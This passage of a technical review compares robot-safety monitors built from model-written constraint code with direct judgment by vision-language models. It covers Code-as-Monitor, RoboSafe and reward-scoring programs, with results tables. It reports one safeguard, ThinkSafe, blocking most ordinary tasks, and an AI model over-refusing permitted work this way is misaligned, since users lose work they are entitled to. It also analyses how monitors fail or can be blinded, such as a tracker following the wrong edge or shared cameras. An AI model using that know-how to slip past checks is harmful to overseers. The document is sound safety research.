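In the tests of STPR, GPT-4o drew poor paths but described the forbidden regions correctly. A model can therefore be bad at one task and good at another, so the poor paths are not evidence against asking a model to judge an action.

### Code that watches the arm

The closest thing to a direct comparison for arms comes from Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Code-as-Monitor*. Their system does not choose the arm's motion. It watches while another controller moves the arm, and it stops the motion when something has gone wrong or is about to. It works like this:

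1. GPT-4o receives images from two cameras and the instruction. It names the next sub-goal and writes constraints in words. Some must hold throughout, such as keeping a pan level, and others only at the end, such as having the pan above the stove.
2. A segmentation model called ConSeg, which Zhou and colleagues trained for this purpose, outlines the object that each constraint concerns and then the relevant part of it. It also states whether the constraint needs a point, a line or a surface.
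3. Software uses depth data to turn the outlined part into 3D points. It keeps a few representative points and joins them into a constraint element. Two points along the edge of a book form a line, and three or more on a pan form a surface.
4. Software draws the numbered elements onto the images. GPT-4o then writes a short program that takes the elements' positions and returns true or false, with a reason.
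5. A point tracker follows the elements while the arm moves, and the program runs on the new positions without calling GPT-4o again. If it returns false, the arm stops and GPT-4o uses the reason to plan again.

For the cup of water, the program might look like this (an invented example):

```python
def check(rim):                        # three tracked points on the cup's rim
    normal = np.cross(rim[1] - rim[0], rim[2] - rim[0])
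    tilt = np.degrees(np.arccos(abs(normal[2]) / np.linalg.norm(normal)))
    if tilt > 15:
        return False, "the cup is tilting"
    return True, ""
```

The element represents only the plane of the cup's rim, so the same few lines of code would work for a mug or a pan. But the result depends on how accurately the three points are measured. If the depth camera places one side of an 8 cm rim 2 cm too high, a level cup appears to tilt by 14°, which is almost enough for a false alarm. The same error in the other direction could hide a real tilt.

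### The same scenes, with a model asked repeatedly

The baseline in these tests was DoReMi, a 2023 system that repeatedly shows a vision-language model the current image and asks whether anything has gone wrong. Zhou and colleagues replaced its original model with GPT-4o, so both monitors used the same model. While the robots worked, the researchers made them drop objects, moved their targets or tilted what they were holding.

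| Task | Runs per method | Success, base controller | Success, repeated queries | Success, written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks that may drop | 60 | 21.7% | 76.7% | 88.3% |
| Stack blocks with placement errors up to 3 cm | 60 | 15.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Sweep half of the blocks into an area | 60 | 0% | 16.7% | 75.0% |
| Put a pen in a holder | 40 | 17.5% | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| Stand a book on a shelf | 40 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 65.0% |
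| Pour tea | 40 | 17.5% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Pick and place, real arm | 240 | 0% | 74.2% | 94.6% |

(The stacking rows give the most severe disturbance of each kind. The pen, book and tea rows each include ten runs without a disturbance.)

On the pen, book and tea tasks combined, the robot succeeded in 61 of 120 runs with written code, 24 with repeated queries and 26 with no monitor. Repeated queries therefore gave no overall benefit on these tasks, probably because false alarms offset the gains from catching real failures. In the stacking task, for example, GPT-4o wrongly judged that a green block had fallen off a red one, and the robot repeated a step it had already completed.

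Written code was also faster. The pen task took an average of 102 seconds with code and 178 with repeated queries, including model calls, and used 25,800 tokens instead of 54,500. The book task took 93 seconds instead of 127 and used 18,700 tokens instead of 38,700. The average savings that Zhou and colleagues report, 34.8% of the time and 52.2% of the tokens, cover only these two tasks because no run with repeated queries completed the tea task. In the stacking tests, code saved time even though the measured times excluded model calls, because the robot noticed problems earlier and made fewer unnecessary corrections.

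The results from another set of simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer and turning a tap, deserve little weight. Success was 97.1% with code, 88.0% with repeated queries and 91.3% with the controller alone. Zhou and colleagues discarded every run that a monitor flagged and started a new one, so false alarms did not lower the success rate. The success rate with repeated queries is also exactly 3.3 points below the rate with the controller alone on all six tasks, and six separate measurements would hardly ever produce that pattern.

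All of these tests concern task failures. A tilted teapot is a hazard as well as a failure, but nobody tested whether the code would keep tea away from a laptop. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their elements can't represent flowing water. A monitor of this kind could therefore detect a tilting cup but not a leaking one.

### How much of the advantage comes from the code

The written code had much better information than DoReMi's model, which judged single images. The code received 3D positions from two cameras through a specially trained segmentation model, which Zhou and colleagues had also fine-tuned on 100 recordings from each simulator.

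When the researchers removed parts of the system on the book task, much of the advantage disappeared:

| Monitor on the book task | Average success |
|---|---|
| Written code, full system | 65.0% |
| Written code, points not joined into elements | 55.0% |
| Written code, general-purpose vision model instead of ConSeg | 42.5% |
| Written code, front camera only | 40.0% |
| Repeated queries | 37.5% |

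With a single camera, written code did about as well as repeated queries. Most of the gap on this task therefore seems to come from better measurements, which a model judging directly could also use.

A test on driving suggests that a model acting as judge would benefit from having software calculate spatial relationships first. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested whether four models could tell if a car's planned trajectory matched the manoeuvre that the driving system had described in words. Given raw coordinates, the models had F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62. (F1 combines the share of real problems caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) The scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.82 when software first calculated the trajectory's position relative to the lane, though false alarms remained common.

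A model used as a judge also needs information about what happened earlier. In one test in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to close the lids of a box. A model given only a single image could not detect whether the lids had moved, and simply reported failure once the time limit passed.

Direct judgment can be more accurate when perception is not an obstacle. *NEXUS* (2026) checks the actions of software agents, using text rather than camera input. On 200 test cases, GPT-4o judging directly had an F1 score of 0.956, compared with 0.881 for the structured monitor. GPT-4o took about 1.2 seconds per decision, and the monitor took 0.2 milliseconds.

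GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and both written code and direct judgment have improved since. Decision models such as Jev are now fast enough to review each proposed action, but not to catch a tilting cup. A cup tilting at 30° per second would pass the 15° limit in half a second, before the model had answered. For written code, *VLCP* (2026) rewrites the robot's control code every few steps during a task, whereas *Code-as-Monitor* only detects a failure and triggers another attempt. AgentChord, which *SimPT* (2026) describes, prepares recovery plans before the robot starts, so that a detected failure can trigger one immediately. *MotorMind* notes that rewriting code during a task adds delay, while code fixed in advance can't adapt to unexpected changes.

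No published study seems to have run generated constraint code and a 2026 decision model on the same manipulation scenes. Testing both approaches with a single camera and again with tracked 3D positions would separate the effect of writing the rule as code from the effect of measuring the scene well.

### Programs that score progress

A similar dispute concerns rewards for training. A model can look at each image and score the robot's progress, or write a program that does the scoring. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) favored programs, arguing that direct scoring is slow, varies between calls and can't be inspected.

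In one study, GPT-4 inferred a task's goal from an image of the start and another of the finished result, divided the task into sub-tasks, and wrote scripts to detect when each was complete. The scripts were then run on two expert runs and 100 random ones. To pass, a script had to register its sub-task as complete in both expert runs and in fewer than 10% of the random ones. One script for picking up a key failed because it checked only whether the agent was near the key, which was true in 43% of random runs. GPT-4 replaced it with a script that checked whether the key had disappeared from the image.

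The scripts handled their own perception, mostly with rules about colour and shape, which are easy to read but break easily. One script recognised an M-shaped block as a large blue object with more than four corners, and GPT-4 failed 11 times before it could identify that block. Shadows and overlapping objects also caused problems, and the researchers kept the colours of the relevant objects fixed.

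Agents generally learned better from the generated rewards than from the environments' own rewards, which came only at the end of a task. But Venuto and colleagues did not test direct visual scoring.

In *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model lists the sub-goals and makes an initial guess about which are complete. It also writes two functions for each sub-goal, one returning positions where the object could be if the sub-goal is complete and one returning positions where it could be if not. A vision model tracks the objects. A particle filter then maintains 100 guesses about which sub-goals are complete and favours those that fit the tracked positions.

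The alternative asked the same model about the sub-goals at every step. These are the results for sorting cubes into bowls, over 50 recorded episodes:

| Model | Accuracy, asked every step | Accuracy, written functions | Time, asked every step | Time, written functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 90.6% | 173 s | 49 s |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 68.8% | 94.6% | 36 s | 31 s |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.1% | 83.3% | 15 s | 13 s |

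Written functions were more accurate than direct judgment with all three models on all four simulated tasks, by 6 to 41 percentage points. The number of queries for the task in the table fell from 872 to 200, but the time often fell much less because tracking objects also takes time.

Part of the gain comes from the filter. When the arm briefly hides a cube, the filter still has its earlier estimate, while a model given only the current image has to guess. A fairer comparison would apply the same filter to the model's answers.

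Zhao and colleagues also trained robots with *Code as Reward* and with a reward learned from a model's preferences between pairs of images, but both produced worse policies than their own method. Specially trained scorers have since improved. *RoboReward* (2026) reports an average error of 0.665 for its own visual scorer, compared with 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics. On two real-arm tasks, training with its scores closed much of the gap to training with human scores. The every-step results above therefore probably understate how well direct scoring now works.

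### Writing a rule for each action

Constraint code can also be written during the task. In *RoboSafe* (2025), a model writes new predicates each time the robot proposes an action, which combines written code with direct judgment.

Before each action, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the visible objects and their properties, such as whether they are sharp. Software retrieves the three most relevant examples from a memory of safe and risky situations. The model reasons about the hazard and writes predicates, for instance that the held object must not be a knife, fork or hammer. Python runs them, and any predicate that detects a risk blocks the action.

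A separate set of predicates covers hazards that develop over time. The model derives them from the instruction at the start. They come in three types:

- a prerequisite, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before turning it on;
- an obligation, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on;
- an adjacency rule, which requires one action to follow another immediately.

If the robot breaks one of these rules, software inserts the missing action into its plan.

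The tests took place in a simulated household, where three agents built on GPT-4o chose whole actions such as switching on an appliance. ThinkSafe, one of the rivals, asks a model to judge each action directly. AgentSpec checks actions against rules written by people. The figures are averages over the three agents:

| Safeguard | Hazardous instructions carried out | Ordinary tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
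|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| *RoboSafe* | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

ThinkSafe stopped nearly as many hazardous instructions as the generated predicates did, but it also stopped most ordinary tasks. Direct judgment does not necessarily have this problem, since safe success rose for every planner when Zhu and colleagues added LEASH. The generated predicates also benefited from the retrieved examples, which ThinkSafe lacked.

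The result for long tasks is more informative about the two approaches. If a robot fails to turn off the stove, there is no dangerous action to reject. A judge that reviews only proposed actions can easily miss this omission, whereas code that requires the stove to be turned off keeps counting the steps while it is on. Even so, the robot planned fewer than four in ten of these tasks safely.

The reported delay presumably leaves out the time needed to write the predicates. Each action took 0.15 seconds with the predicates and 0.13 without a safeguard, and the extra 0.02 seconds is too short for a call to a large vision-language model. The evidence from a real arm consists of two demonstrations, in which the system stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube on a figure of a person.

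The memory is another weak point. After an action, the software stores any new predicates that ran without an error. A predicate that runs but misses the hazard can therefore enter the memory and serve as an example for later ones.

### Comparison by criterion

| Criterion | Written code | Direct judgment | Tested head to head? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Better at angles, distances and counts when it has good 3D measurements | Better in one test on text, with no camera involved | Yes, by Zhou and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, with 2024 models |
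| Delay | Slow to write, then fast enough to check continuously | 1.5 to 2 seconds per review with a decision model | Yes with 2024 models, no with decision models |
| Repeatability | Same answer for the same measurements, once the code is fixed | Can vary between calls | No |
| Ease of inspection | People can read and test the rule | People can review past scores, but there is no rule to read | No |
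| Unforeseen hazards | Only if an existing rule happens to cover them | Possible, if a review takes place in time | Only in part, by *RoboSafe* |
| Dependence on perception | Needs correct objects and positions | Needs a clear view, and is weak at judging depth | Only in part, through the book task |

Repeatability depends on when the model writes the code. A program that an engineer has tested and saved gives repeatable results. A system that writes new predicates for every action loses most of this advantage, because two requests for the same monitor may produce code with different tolerances, and one version may have no tilt limit.

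In practice, these systems also lose much of the chance to inspect code before use. *Code-as-Monitor* generates its program at the start of each sub-goal, moments before the arm moves, so a person would have to stop the robot to read it. Software runs every branch of the program first, but this mainly catches code that crashes. The tolerances come from a list people wrote for common tasks, or from the model for unfamiliar ones. Zhou and colleagues leave the effect of varying these tolerances in diverse conditions to future work.

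There is little evidence on how well either written code or direct judgment handles unforeseen hazards. The hazardous instructions in the household tests were mostly explicit, such as pouring water on a laptop. The tests did not include surprises such as a cat jumping onto the table halfway through a task. Existing code would have no rule for the cat, and LEASH's reviewer might see it too late.

Accuracy also has to include false alarms, because stopping a robot unnecessarily delays its task. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates the break-even false-alarm rate for a monitor that stops the robot and resets the task after each alarm. Under the paper's timing assumptions, that rate is only 2.78% to 3.32%, even for a detector that identifies every failure immediately. If that limit applies to a whole run and a judge reviews ten actions independently, each review can have a false-alarm rate of only about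 0.3%. The calculation measures only time to completion, though, and false alarms are easier to accept when a missed failure could burn someone's hand.

### Dividing the work

A combined system could give each method the part it does best. For the cup and the laptop, the work might be divided like this:

1. Before the arm moves, a language model names the hazards and writes code for the laptop's forbidden region and the cup's tilt limit. Software tests the code on labelled examples.
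2. While the arm moves, the code checks tracked positions continuously and can stop the arm without waiting for a model.
3. A decision model reviews the camera images before the arm starts, before it releases the cup and whenever a new object appears. It looks for hazards that the code does not cover.
4. If the decision model finds one, the arm waits while the language model adds a rule.

LEASH's commit gate is already a simple version of this division, since ordinary code triggers a model's review. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists another combination, SafeGate, which joins a safety gate with written contracts and the theorem prover Z3.

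Adding a second check usually catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* combined a fast statistical detector for erratic motion with a vision-language model that checked for lack of progress. In one set of tests, the combination caught every failure, but the false-alarm rate rose to 13%, about four times the break-even rate in *RESCUE*, although the tasks and the consequences of errors differ. A combined system would therefore do better to pause and check again after an alarm than to reset the whole task.

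The benefit also depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. Suppose the code and the judge each miss 10% of hazards. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard only 1% of the time. But suppose that in 5% of cases something defeats both, such as a cloth over the laptop, and that their other errors are independent. The chance that both miss is then

$$0.05 + 0.95\times\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^2 \approx 0.053,$$

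which is five times as high.

Both checks could fail for the same reason. If the same model writes the code and judges the action, it may miss the same hazard both times. If both checks use one camera, both miss any object hidden from it. A false label from a shared detector is worse, because both checks receive the same misidentified object with no sign of a problem.

This complicates the most promising way to improve a judge, which is to give it calculated distances and angles. These measurements would probably make it more accurate, as they did for Yu and colleagues, but would also expose it to the code's tracking errors. If the tracker loses the rim of the cup and follows the edge of the table instead, the code calculates a tilt of zero, and a judge that relies on this number may approve the motion while water runs onto the keyboard. A judge from a different model family, with its own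 camera and the raw image alongside the measurements, would be more likely to detect the error.
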